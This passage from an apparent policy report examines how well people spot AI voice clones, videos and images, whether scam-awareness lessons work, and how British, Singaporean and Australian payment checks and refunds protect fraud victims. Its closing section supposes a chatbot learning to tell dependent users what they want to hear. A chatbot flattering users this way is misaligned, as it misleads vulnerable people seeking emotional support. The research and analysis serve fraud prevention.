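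People might do better on a real call, because the clips averaged about five seconds and listeners were more accurate with longer ones. The speakers were also strangers, whereas a grandmother knows her grandson's voice. But familiarity may not help much. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers identified only about 23% of fake videos of people familiar to them, although these fakes may have been better made because there is more footage of well-known people.

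Recent AI video is about as hard to judge. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed silent five-second clips of people speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 53% of the clips from seven recent video generators as fake, compared with 70% to 75% of the fakes in two earlier collections.

Still images are easier to judge. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that 1,664 adults judged 85% of portraits correctly when the fakes came from models available in July 2025. Two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-generated, so the 85% should be compared with the score of about 67% that someone would get by calling every picture AI. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, used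 a wider range of images, including fakes that had gone viral. Participants who got no lesson recognised 61% of the fakes.

| Material | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Recent AI videos (Shykula and colleagues) | 53% | 76% | 64% |
| AI images (Geissler and colleagues, no lesson) | 61% | 84% | 73% |

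Guessing would give an average of 50%. Shykula and colleagues understate their volunteers' ability when they describe 53% as barely above chance, because the volunteers called only 24% of the genuine videos fake and so could see some difference. With the most convincing generator, however, they recognised just 25% of the fakes, so they were no more likely to call those videos fake than to call genuine videos fake.

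Newer fakes can be easier to spot than older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found that untrained people judged 75% to 82% of single face images correctly when the fakes came from GPT-5, but only about 57% when they came from a 2020 model. The GPT-5 faces often looked too perfect. Developers could correct that in a later model, so relying on this flaw would be unwise.

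### Who does better

Older people did about as well as younger people in two studies. Age made no significant difference to answers in the voice study, whose listeners were between 18 and 77. Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, asked 106 younger adults (20 years old on average) and 108 older ones (70 on average) to sort scam emails from genuine ones. The younger group recognised 74% of the scams and the older group 73%, though the older group was slightly more likely to reject genuine emails.

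Age made a larger difference with portraits. Among people using phones, Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points for a 40-year age difference. Among people using computers, it fell by about 9 points for the same age difference. Small screens may hide the details that reveal a fake, but few older participants used a computer, so the comparison is rough.

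Geissler and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither age nor education predicted how well people recognised AI images. Their older participants may have been unusually skilled because they were recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website, but this can't fully explain the lack of an age effect. Guo and colleagues also recruited there and found that people aged 18 to 24 did best before training.

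Experience with AI seems to help more than schooling does. Kim and Kim found that people who encountered AI more often were more accurate, and *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports that people with more experience of generative AI were better at recognising fake videos. But in the study by Geissler and colleagues, people who spent more time on social media did slightly worse.

Digital skill therefore probably still gives people some advantage in spotting AI pictures. The evidence that it helps with voices is weaker, and even the technical students missed almost half of the recent AI videos. None of these studies measured digital literacy with practical tasks, so they can't show how large the remaining advantage is. But the voice results fit the idea that AI narrows the gap between more and less skilled people by fooling both groups.

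### What lessons achieve

Geissler and colleagues compared five short lessons on AI images with no lesson. Guo and colleagues tested videos with practice questions, and Alberts and colleagues taught people the warning signs of scam emails.

Three other trials looked at fraud more directly. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke et al., 2022) tested brief online lessons about investment fraud. *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (Scheibe et al., 2014) tested telephone warnings to past fraud victims. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) studied about 19,500 hospital staff.

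| Trial | What researchers measured | Effect | When they measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler and colleagues | Image quiz | Best lesson: 13 points more fakes recognised | At once; weaker after two weeks |
| Guo and colleagues | Image quiz | Better in 13 of 20 comparisons | At once; little change after five months |
| Alberts and colleagues | Email quiz | More caution, no better judgement | At once only |
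| Burke and colleagues | Interest in invented investments | Less interest in fraudulent offers | At once; weaker months later |
| Scheibe and colleagues | Response to a mock scam call | Fewer people accepted | Weeks later |
| Ho and colleagues | Clicks on simulated phishing emails at work | Very small | During normal work |

The most effective lesson in the trial by Geissler and colleagues described five kinds of error, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, and showed an example of each. People who took it recognised 74% of the AI images, compared with 61% of those who got no lesson. The same descriptions without pictures raised recognition by 7.5 percentage points. Neither a game nor ten rounds of practice with feedback made a clear difference. Nor did a short explanation of how AI generates images, although this knowledge is part of AI literacy. However, a warning that chatbots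 can manipulate people made Americans harder to persuade, perhaps because they then knew what to be careful about.

Two studies suggest that people lose roughly a third to two-thirds of the gain within two weeks. In the first, the best lesson's advantage shrank from 13 points to about 5, and the remaining advantage could be due to chance. In the second, with 600 people, it shrank from about 13 points to 9 and was still statistically significant.

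Guo and colleagues found no significant decline after five months among the 342 of the original 524 participants who returned. Their lessons were longer and included practice, which may explain the difference. But every participant got a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test. The people who returned may also have been the most interested.

In that trial, lessons about one image generator worked best. A lesson about GPT-5 raised accuracy on single GPT-5 images from 82% to 94%, whereas a general lesson left it at about 75%. But the general lesson is more realistic, because someone looking at a stranger's profile picture doesn't know which generator might have made it.

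It may be harder to train people to recognise AI voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices, but the listeners got no better at telling them from real ones. Longer training might work, but there is little reason yet to expect a short course to protect people from cloned voices.

It isn't clear whether lessons narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled people. In the trial by Geissler and colleagues, the written descriptions helped less educated people more, and the game helped older people more. The researchers looked at many combinations of lesson and group, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

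### Learning to distrust everything

Someone who labels every message a scam will catch every scam. Researchers therefore need to check whether a lesson makes people better at telling scams from genuine messages or just more likely to call any message a scam.

Alberts and colleagues found only the second effect. Participants judged 24 emails, half of them scams, and then another 24 after the lesson. For one group, the lesson was a list of warning signs, such as misspellings, urgency and requests for sensitive information. A second group read the list and also practised finding the signs in three scam emails. A control group got no lesson.

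| After the lesson | Scams recognised | Genuine emails accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 67% | 63% |
| Read the warning signs | 80% | 54% |
| Read and practised | 81% | 46% |

The practice group recognised more scams but rejected over half of the genuine emails. They got no better at telling the two apart, whether they were younger or older. Even so, both groups that got a lesson became more confident in their answers. The warning signs may have been too common in genuine emails, since banks and shops also write urgently and ask people to click links.

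More caution can still be worthwhile. Suppose one email in 20 is a scam and people behave as they did in the quiz. Among 1,000 emails, the practice lesson would help someone recognise 7 more scams but lead them to reject about 160 more genuine emails. The lesson would be worthwhile if falling for a scam did more than about 23 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine email. That is plausible when the genuine email is an advert, but less so when it is a hospital appointment notice or a fraud alert from a bank.

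Lessons on images can also make people doubt real ones. The general lesson that Guo and colleagues tested made people more likely to call real photos fake in three of the five comparisons. With one generator, overall accuracy on single images fell from 88% to 81%. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their evidence does not fully support this. People who took the best lesson recognised 80% of the real images, compared with 84% for those who had no lesson, and the results are compatible with a drop of up to 9 points. In the second study, the best lesson caused no such drop, but the game did.

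### From the quiz to real life

People taking a quiz know that some of the items are fake and only have to look for them. The voice study gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Listeners who knew that some voices were AI-generated recognised 61% of the clones. Listeners who hadn't been told about AI, and only had to say whether two clips came from the same person, accepted the clone as the same person about 80% of the time. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but people can't use a lesson on spotting fakes if it never occurs to them that a call might be fake.

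A real scam also puts pressure on people. The caller may be crying or threatening arrest, and the victim has to decide what to do rather than tick "real" or "fake". Even a correct judgement may not change behaviour. The best image lesson reduced people's willingness to share pictures they had recognised as fake, from 15% to 6%, but the effect had gone after two weeks and did not appear in the second study. Lessons about false news have had a similar problem.

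Burke and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing real decisions by asking people how interested they were in investment offers, some of them fraudulent. Their lessons on spotting fraud reduced interest in the fraudulent offers, and a reminder helped the effect last. But the offers were invented, so participants had no money at stake, and no fraudster had spent weeks winning their trust.

The trial by Ho and colleagues is more realistic, because hospital staff received the simulated phishing emails in their work inboxes among their other email. Training produced only a very small gain, which is a strong reason to doubt that quiz results carry over to a busy day at work. The result is weaker evidence about pensioners who have never had any training, since the staff may already have known the basic advice.

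The results of the telephone trial were more encouraging. Scheibe and colleagues had someone call past fraud victims with a mock scam some weeks after the warning, and fewer of those who had been warned agreed to it. A warning about a different scam also helped, though people warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright. Because these people had fallen for fraud before, they had more room to improve than hospital staff. Their task was also easier than the one taught in an image lesson, since they only had to remember that such calls happen and say no, without judging whether a voice or picture was real. But the trial took place before AI voice cloning was widely available, and refusing a stranger is easier than refusing someone who sounds like a grandson.

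### Who gets the training

Most of these trials relied on people who had signed up and were paid or given course credit to finish. Researchers also removed those who didn't pay attention. A public course would have neither advantage and, like the news course for older Americans, would probably miss the least confident internet users. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, interviewed people aged 70 to 94 and found that some could not believe they would fall for a cloned voice, so they may see little reason to enrol.

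Shame may also keep people away from training. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) notes that many older victims are reluctant to report a scam or seek help, partly because of stigma. A course advertised for scam victims might therefore miss many of them.

Employers can require staff to take training, but this leaves out retired and unemployed people. Scheibe and colleagues instead called known victims, who didn't have to enrol and whom fraudsters may well target again. This approach only works if the authorities know who the victims are, and most never file a complaint. The call could also look like a scam, especially to someone who has learned to distrust strangers on the phone.

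### Habits that need no detection

Trying to recognise fakes would be a poor defence even for someone who did it as well as the listeners in the voice study. If one in 100 calls that sounded like a relative came from a voice clone, that person would suspect about 33 of the 100, and only about one suspicion in 54 would be right. They would soon stop acting on their suspicions, or would offend many relatives by wrongly suspecting them.

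People can check who is calling even if they can't tell a cloned voice from a real one. Someone who gets an urgent call that sounds like their grandson can hang up and ring the number already saved in their phone. If the grandson answers and knows nothing about the call, he didn't make it, however convincing the voice was. The number has to be one the person already had, because a number given by the caller may lead back to the fraudster.

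LaRubbio and colleagues discussed such habits in focus groups with 37 residents of an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. Many already contacted relatives to check suspicious messages. One woman would ask the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, then ring that person herself. Some families had agreed on a code word. Another woman got rid of a caller claiming to be her grandson by saying she had three grandsons and asking which one he was.

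Each habit has a weakness. The relative may not answer when called back, and a frightened person may not want to wait. A fraudster may find the answer to a family question on social media. Participants thought code words and family questions worked well, but people will use them only if they already suspect something. A family could avoid this problem by agreeing to call back after every urgent request for money. Nobody would then have to decide whether a particular call sounds wrong, and a genuine grandson would have no reason to be offended.

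Some participants ignored calls from unknown numbers on the advice of younger relatives. One participant's grandson said that if a call was important, the caller would leave a message. Ignoring these calls protects people from many phone scams, but participants said it had also made them miss important information, including urgent medical notifications. People who call back instead are less likely to miss such information.

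Calling a known number could also expose someone posing as a bank, a computer company or a government office. It helps much less with most investment and romance scams, which cost older Americans far more, because the supposed investor or lover is the fraudster and will answer the call.

Asking a relative or friend before sending money could help with those scams too, since an outsider hasn't spent months coming to trust the fraudster. But "digital arrest" callers order their victims to tell nobody, and someone in a secret romance may not want advice. The relative or friend also has to recognise the scam, and a son who believes in the same trading platform won't. Romance scammers may be especially drawn to people without close family or friends, who have nobody to ask.

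Most of the evidence for these habits comes from people saying that they use them. LaRubbio and colleagues did not test whether the habits prevented any losses, and their participants lived together in one facility and mostly had relatives to call. Researchers could learn more fairly easily by asking a randomly chosen half of a group of families to agree on a call-back rule. Some months later, they could place mock emergency calls to all the families, with everyone's prior consent, and count how many people in each half checked before agreeing to pay.

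## Payment checks, blocking and refunds

Banks, phone companies and the police can protect people who fail to recognise a scam. They can check a payment before it leaves, stop it, freeze the money when it arrives or refund the loss. Britain has gone furthest with refunds. Victims of the frauds its refund rule covers now get most of their money back, but it is less clear that criminals are stealing less.

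### Checking the payee's name

In authorised payment fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the payment. Passwords and security codes don't stop it, because the account holder is using them. British banks used to send money by account number alone, whatever name the customer had typed. In 2020 the largest banks introduced Confirmation of Payee, which compares that name with the one on the receiving account and warns the customer if the two differ.

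The check can help when a fraudster substitutes their own account details in a genuine transaction. For example, a house buyer might get an email that seems to come from their solicitor and gives new account details for the deposit. The check does little against a fake investment firm, because the victim intends to pay that firm. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports losses from these two types of scam separately in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

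| Type of scam | Could a name mismatch reveal it? | Losses, 2020 | Losses, 2025 | Share returned, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices with false account details | Often | £68.8m | £41.3m | 48% |
| Fake company bosses | Often | £4.8m | £5.6m | 20% |
| Fake police or bank staff | Often | £90.9m | £55.5m | 80% |
| Other impersonation | Often | £55.7m | £36.9m | 80% |
| Purchases | Rarely | £51.1m | £118.1m | 78% |
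| Investments | Rarely | £109.4m | £221.5m | 48% |
| Romance | Rarely | £17.8m | £39.2m | 67% |
| Advance fees | Rarely | £22.2m | £58.4m | 60% |

Losses in the first four rows fell from about £220 million to £139 million, while losses in the last four more than doubled, from about £200 million to £437 million. We would expect this pattern if the name check worked, but it could have other causes. Losses in the first four rows rose to about £284 million in 2021, after the largest banks had started checking names, before falling. UK Finance credits publicity and warnings during payment for the fall in scams by fake police and bank staff. Fraudsters may also have switched to scams in which the name matches.

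The check depends on the customer taking the warning seriously, so it is not quite a default protection. A caller posing as the bank's fraud team can say that the "safe account" is in a colleague's name and that the customer should ignore the warning.

### Who pays for a refund

Before October 2024, refunds depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, banks that had signed it refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned.

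Banks must now refund fraud victims for most transfers between British accounts. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the receiving bank must cover half. Receiving banks generally paid nothing before, so they had little financial reason to look for customers moving stolen money.

The duty covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. Victims have 13 months to claim, and the bank can deduct up to £100. The duty does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers to another account the customer controls, or ordinary disputes with a genuine seller.

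A bank can also refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, for instance by ignoring its warnings, reporting the scam late or refusing to answer questions about it. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* describes the standard as gross negligence, so an ordinary mistake should not disqualify anyone from a refund.

Banks cannot apply the care test or the £100 deduction to customers whose vulnerability seriously affected their ability to protect themselves. The rules define a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British banks, lists poor digital skills among those circumstances. British refund rules therefore come closer than the EU's AI Act to protecting people because their digital skills are weak. But Frontier Economics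 found that firms identified vulnerability in 2% to 38% of claims, depending on the firm, so two banks may treat customers with the same difficulties differently.

### Refunds before and after the rule

How much refunds have improved depends on which losses we count. Frontier Economics estimates that the share of money refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a rate of 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026, but leaves out claims that banks judged to fall outside the rule. The 65% figure is closer to what victims as a whole experience.

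UK Finance's longer series shows less change. It covers all authorised payment fraud, including payments abroad and by large companies. The last row comes from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which reports UK Finance's latest figures.

| Period in which banks closed the case | Losses | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £583m | 44% |
| 2022 | £485m | 59% |
| 2023 | £460m | 62% |
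| 2024 | £484m | 56% |
| 2025 | £576m | 61% |
| First half of 2026 | £316m | 65% |

Victims got back 62% of their losses in 2023, before the duty existed, and 61% in 2025, its first full year. One reason the share didn't rise is that investment scams grew from 23% of losses to 38%, and banks return less of the money lost to them. Some of the cases closed in 2025 also involved payments made before the duty took effect. The gain is clearer for purchase scams, which victims usually notice within weeks. The share returned for these rose from 65% in 2023 to 78% in 2025.

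Refunds still vary widely between firms. Frontier Economics reports that firms that had followed the voluntary code refunded 48% to 94% of losses, while the others refunded 21% to 45%. Some of this variation arises because firms record claims differently and because some firms' customers make more payments that the rule does not cover. But firms also judge similar cases differently. One rejected over a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others rejected none for that reason.

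### Has the rule reduced fraud?

In mid-2026, two reports seemed to contradict each other on UK losses. Frontier Economics estimated that losses had fallen by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023, while UK Finance reported that they had risen by 19% in 2025.

The main difference is that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, whereas Frontier Economics counted it when the victim paid. The date of payment is better for judging the rule, because a case that closed in 2025 may involve money that left the account in 2023. But to compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams reported within six months, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. The estimate therefore misses many of the most expensive scams, as UK Finance (2026) objected when the evaluation came out.

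Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's total hardly changed, from £352 million in 2023 to £355 million in 2025. Some of that money went abroad, where the rule doesn't apply. So the two reports are compatible if domestic transfer losses fell for scams that victims discover quickly, while losses from investment scams and payments abroad grew.

The latest figures on investment scams give reason for doubt. Losses reached £126.3 million in the first half of 2026, more than half the total for 2025. Many of these victims may have paid before October 2024, but that explanation becomes less plausible every month.

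Even the fall in quickly discovered scams may not be entirely due to the rule, which applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies instead on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by 52% to 94%, whereas the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This is what we would expect if the rule worked, because the worst firms had the most to lose from paying half of each refund. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, but reductions this large are hard to explain by chance alone. Many firms also said in interviews that the rule had led them to tighten their controls or to do so sooner.

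Other changes happened around the same time. In October 2024, the month the refund duty began, a separate law gave British banks up to four business days to investigate a suspicious payment before sending it. Banks were also improving their detection software for other reasons. But fraud might have grown without the rule, as more payments moved online and criminals adopted AI. If so, a comparison with 2023 understates the rule's effect.

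Some fraud probably moved to other kinds of payment. Frontier Economics estimates that individuals' losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began in 2023 and the estimate comes from only 13 firms. The consumer group Which? sees the rise in payments abroad and within the same bank as a sign that AI has made scams more sophisticated. A simpler explanation is that the refund duty covers neither of these two kinds of payment, so banks have less reason to stop them.

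This displacement could cancel most of the benefit. The £73 million fall exceeds the £44 million to £56 million a year that Frontier Economics estimates firms spend on extra prevention and administration. If slowly reported scams fell in proportion, the benefit would grow by £18 million. But if the rule also caused the whole £39 million rise in payments abroad, the net result, including that £18 million, would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Victims would still gain from the refunds, but the country as a whole would be about as well off as before in money terms.

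### Singapore's messages, locks and police orders

Britain is the only country that requires banks to refund victims of authorised payment fraud, according to Seers of Reuters. Singapore has put more effort into interrupting scams.

In December 2021 fraudsters sent texts that appeared on people's phones in the same thread as real messages from OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks. About 790 customers lost S$13.7 million. Even a careful reader had few ways to tell the texts were fake, because phones group texts by the sender's name and anyone could send texts under the bank's name. Since January 2023, organisations that send texts under a name have had to register it, and texts from unregistered names are labelled "Likely-SCAM". This protects people from texts sent under a forged name, but fraudsters can still call or use a messaging app.

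Singapore's three largest banks also let customers lock part of their savings. Nobody can move the locked money online until the customer releases it at a branch or cash machine. A stolen password is therefore not enough to take the money, and a customer under a fraudster's influence has time to reconsider before releasing it.

The most forceful measure is the Protection from Scams Act, which parliament passed in January 2025. If the police have good reason to believe that someone is about to pay a fraudster, they can order banks to stop that person's transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing for 30 days, and can extend the order. The person can still ask for money to live on. The government argued that persuasion often fails, and said that victims had made the transfers themselves in 86% of the scams reported in the first nine months of 2024.

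Singapore's police put scam losses at S$652 million in 2023 and S$1.1 billion in 2024, although a single cryptocurrency theft accounted for S$125 million of the 2024 figure. Losses grew despite the text registry and the locks. They then fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, compared with a year earlier. The new police power cannot have caused that fall, because it took effect on 1 July 2025.

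### Australia's shared duties

Australia's approach depends on cooperation between companies. The National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in July 2023, collects reports from the public, banks and government agencies. It passes on details such as fraudulent websites and account numbers so that others can block them.

Losses in the centre's combined figures fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. This is a better record than Britain's or Singapore's over the same period, and the centre may have contributed to it. But the centre existed for only six months of 2023, the year the decline began, and banks were also adding their own payment delays and limits. Losses reported to Scamwatch, the centre's service for the public, rose by 28% in the first four months of 2025, so the decline may not have lasted.

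Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, too late to explain the earlier fall. It allows the government to require banks, phone companies and online platforms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines of up to about A$50 million. Victims don't get an automatic refund. They can seek compensation if a company failed in its duties, but that is much harder to prove than that a scam took place.

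The framework addresses a gap in the British rule, which requires only banks to refund victims. According to Business Quarter, 58% of British cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through phone networks. Banks would obviously benefit from sharing the cost of refunds, but a platform that earns money from a fraudulent advert can remove it before anyone pays, while a bank usually sees only the payment.

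### Freezing money that has already left

When a victim reports a scam quickly, the authorities may be able to freeze the money before the fraudster withdraws it. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team does this by contacting the bank that received the transfer. In 2024 it froze $469 million of the $651.5 million in the cases it took up, or 72%. The "Microsoft Help Desk" victim who wired $49,500 still had a chance of recovering it this way.

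That success rate is a poor guide to the typical victim's chances, because the team takes cases in which it has some hope of finding the money, and a freeze does not guarantee its return. The team froze only about 3% of the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime that year. A victim also has to realise what has happened within hours or days. British victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, according to UK Finance, so the first payment would usually be long gone by the time they reported the scam.

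### Do refunds make people careless?

Someone who expects a refund has less reason to check before paying, just as insurance can make drivers less careful. Banks worry that refunds would therefore increase fraud and that other customers would eventually pay for it.

So far, there is no sign that the refund rule has made customers less careful. Banks rejected 3% of claims for lack of care in the rule's first 18 months, and the Payment Systems Regulator reports that the share has since fallen slightly. This is fairly weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that the care test is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and the rest can't have become careless because of it. The evidence will be more informative as awareness grows.

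There are also reasons to expect the effect to stay small. Most victims believe the payment is genuine, so they aren't knowingly accepting the risk of a scam. A refund doesn't spare them the shame or the weeks of worry. Carelessness seems more likely with small online purchases, where a buyer may half suspect the seller but go ahead because the price is so low. The £100 deduction discourages this kind of gamble.

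### Do delays and blocks go too far?

Scams are a tiny share of payments, so even an accurate detection system will stop many honest payments. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and a bank's software catches 80% of scams but also stops 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it would stop 80 scams and about 10,000 honest payments, including some wages and house deposits. That is about 125 honest payments for every scam stopped.

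Banks can reduce this burden by delaying only risky payments, such as a large first transfer to a new payee. Frontier Economics found that British banks mostly did so and that the use of instant transfers kept growing. But it did not quantify the burden on customers, and even if the average were small, the delays could cause serious trouble for someone who often sends money to relatives abroad.

Sometimes a person can judge better than software. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police. In April 2025 two customers who had paid £16,000 for work on their gutters came back for another £15,000, while the roofers waited outside in a van. Staff called the police, who arrested the two men in the van. The scheme prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025, according to UK Finance, but it only helps people who still go to a branch.

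Blocking a payment against the customer's wishes is harder to justify. Adults are entitled to spend their money foolishly, and the police can't always be sure that a distant lover or an unusual investment is fake. Officers might also be quicker to overrule an 80-year-old than a 40-year-old making the same payment.

Defenders of blocking can reply that the victim chose to help a fiancé or buy shares that don't exist, not to give money to a criminal. Legitimate payments can usually wait a few days, and stolen money is rarely recovered. This is a good argument for a short delay, but it gets weaker as a block continues, because the person has had time to hear the evidence and may still disagree. Singapore's law allows extensions that add up to months, so its fairness depends heavily on how carefully the police use it.

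A lock that customers set up themselves avoids this objection, because they made the earlier decision too. But like the "trusted person" in India's draft rules, it doesn't protect people who are sure they would never need it.

### The cryptocurrency gap

In many investment scams, the victim first moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends the cryptocurrency to the fraudster. The first step looks to the bank like an ordinary transfer to the customer's own account, and the loss happens afterwards. The argument for excluding such payments from the refund duty is that the bank would otherwise have to pay for a theft it could not see.

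But the exclusion weakens protection where losses are largest. A fraudster who knows the rule has a reason to steer victims towards cryptocurrency, and most victims won't know that they lose their right to a refund by going along with it. Banks can still question or delay transfers to exchanges, and many do, but the exclusion gives them less reason to.

### Do people with weak digital skills gain most?

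People who are easier to deceive should benefit more from protection that does not depend on spotting the deception. But nobody has shown that they do, because none of the British, Singaporean or Australian figures break down losses by digital skill.

Getting a refund still requires some skill. Victims have to realise that they were scammed, know that a refund is possible and make a claim. Only about half of British victims of authorised payment fraud ask for their money back, according to a survey cited by Frontier Economics. If the least skilled victims are less likely to ask, as seems plausible, the refund duty could mainly help those who know how to complain. To counter this, banks that learn an account belongs to a fraudster could contact other customers who have paid into it.

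The £100 deduction also takes a larger share of small losses. It is 15% of the average purchase scam (£671) but less than 1% of the average investment scam (about £14,900). A poorer customer who bought a phone that never arrived may therefore lose a larger share than a wealthy investor whose claim the rule covers. The £85,000 cap affects fewer than 1% of eligible claims. Firms that had not followed the old code made the deduction in 93% of cases, compared with 53% at firms that had.

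The duty's preventive benefits are spread more evenly. When a bank closes a fraudster's account to avoid paying refunds, it protects everyone who might have sent money there, including people who have never heard of the rule. India's removal of collect requests also protected people whether or not they knew about the change.

### What still works when AI does the deceiving

AI can make a message or voice more convincing, but it doesn't change where the money goes. It should therefore weaken payment checks less than it weakens safeguards that rely on the customer to recognise a false story.

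| Safeguard | What the customer has to do | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee name check | Heed the warning | A persuasive caller explains the mismatch away |
| Register of text senders | Read the label | The scam moves to calls or messaging apps |
| Account lock | Set it up in advance | A long deception persuades the victim to unlock it |
| Bank delay or police block | Nothing | The caller coaches the victim to give reassuring answers |
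| Freezing stolen money | Report the scam quickly | The victim goes on believing for longer |
| Refund duty | Make a claim | More scams succeed, so refunds cost banks more |

AI affects the refund duty least, since victims are entitled to their money whether a person or a machine deceived them. A good voice clone may strengthen a claim, because a bank would struggle to call someone grossly negligent for believing a voice that sounded like their daughter's. But refunds cost banks money, so if AI greatly increases the number of successful scams, banks may block more legitimate payments or turn away customers they consider risky, who could include people with weak digital skills.

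AI can also deceive banks. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, two firms that sell fraud detection describe criminals using fake faces and invented identities to get past the checks for opening an account. A fraudster who can open an account in any name could choose the name the victim expects to see, and the name check would then show a match. Only the receiving bank is in a position to catch this, so making it pay half of each refund may matter more as the fakes improve.

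## Which groups deceptive AI is likely to harm most

There are three plausible forecasts of whom deceptive AI will harm most. AI could widen the gap between skilled and unskilled users, because unskilled people trust it more and have fewer defences. It could narrow the gap, because good fakes fool skilled users too. Or it could shift the harm to the people who use AI most, many of whom are young and comfortable with technology.

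| Forecast | Why it might happen | What we would see |
|---|---|---|
| The gap widens | Unskilled people believe AI more readily and have fewer ways to check it | Digital skill predicts losses better than it does now |
| The gap narrows | Fakes leave no signs that a skilled person could notice | Skill predicts losses less well, because skilled people lose more |
| Harm follows use | A chatbot can mislead only the people who talk to it | The heaviest users suffer most, even if each conversation is no riskier for them |

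The gap can't both widen and narrow for the same scam, but harm could follow use in either case, because that forecast is about exposure and the other two are mainly about susceptibility.

### How the forecasts fit the earlier cases

The gap is most likely to widen where one piece of knowledge would have protected the victim, as with fake virus warnings and India's collect requests. In the European fraud survey, people who rarely went online also had much higher odds of losing money once they encountered an online fraud. These cases show that people with weak digital skills are at a disadvantage, but not that AI increases it.

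Voice clones and tailored emails are better evidence for a narrower gap between skilled and unskilled people, because both fooled many young or well-educated people. This would not help unskilled people, though, because the gap would narrow by skilled people doing worse.

Harm already follows use in ordinary online fraud, which younger Europeans encounter far more often than those aged 65 and over.

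A single deception can also fit different forecasts at different stages. A cloned voice might convince skilled and unskilled people equally often, which narrows the gap in who believes the call. But if the skilled victims phone their bank within the hour and the others don't, the gap in money lost widens.

### Who talks to chatbots

Figures on AI use are more useful for predicting the harm that chatbots do to their own users than for predicting who will lose money to AI-written scams, which also reach people who have never used a chatbot. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 49% used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The figures for each product below come from the same survey, as given in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

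| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Youngest ÷ oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Gemini | 30% | 34% | 20% | 11% | 2.7 |
| Copilot | 17% | 22% | 19% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Meta AI | 14% | 17% | 13% | 10% | 1.4 |

The last column shows how much more easily older users would have to be misled to offset their lower use. For chatbots as a whole, a user over 65 would have to be 2.9 times as likely to be misled as a user under 30 for both age groups to have the same share of victims. The true threshold is probably higher, because younger people also use chatbots more often. Age made little difference in the tests with scam emails and voice clones, so chatbots probably mislead more young people than old. But spotting a chatbot's mistake is a different task, and nobody has compared the age groups on it directly.

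Use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income Americans to 66% of upper-income ones. The evidence on education is thinner. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a 2025 Brookings Institution analysis in which 57% of Americans, and 67% of those with a degree, had used generative AI for personal purposes. For now, many people with the weakest skills are protected from misleading chatbots because they don't use them. This protection may not last, since people who know less about AI tend to be keener on it.

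The harm also depends on what people use chatbots for. About four in ten adults search for information with them, and 38% of workers use them at work. A wrong answer in these cases may waste an hour or cause some embarrassment. One in ten adults uses them for emotional support, but one in five people under 30 do, or about 30% of chatbot users that age. If a chatbot learned to tell dependent users what they want to hear, as in the approval experiment, it would do the most damage when used for emotional support.

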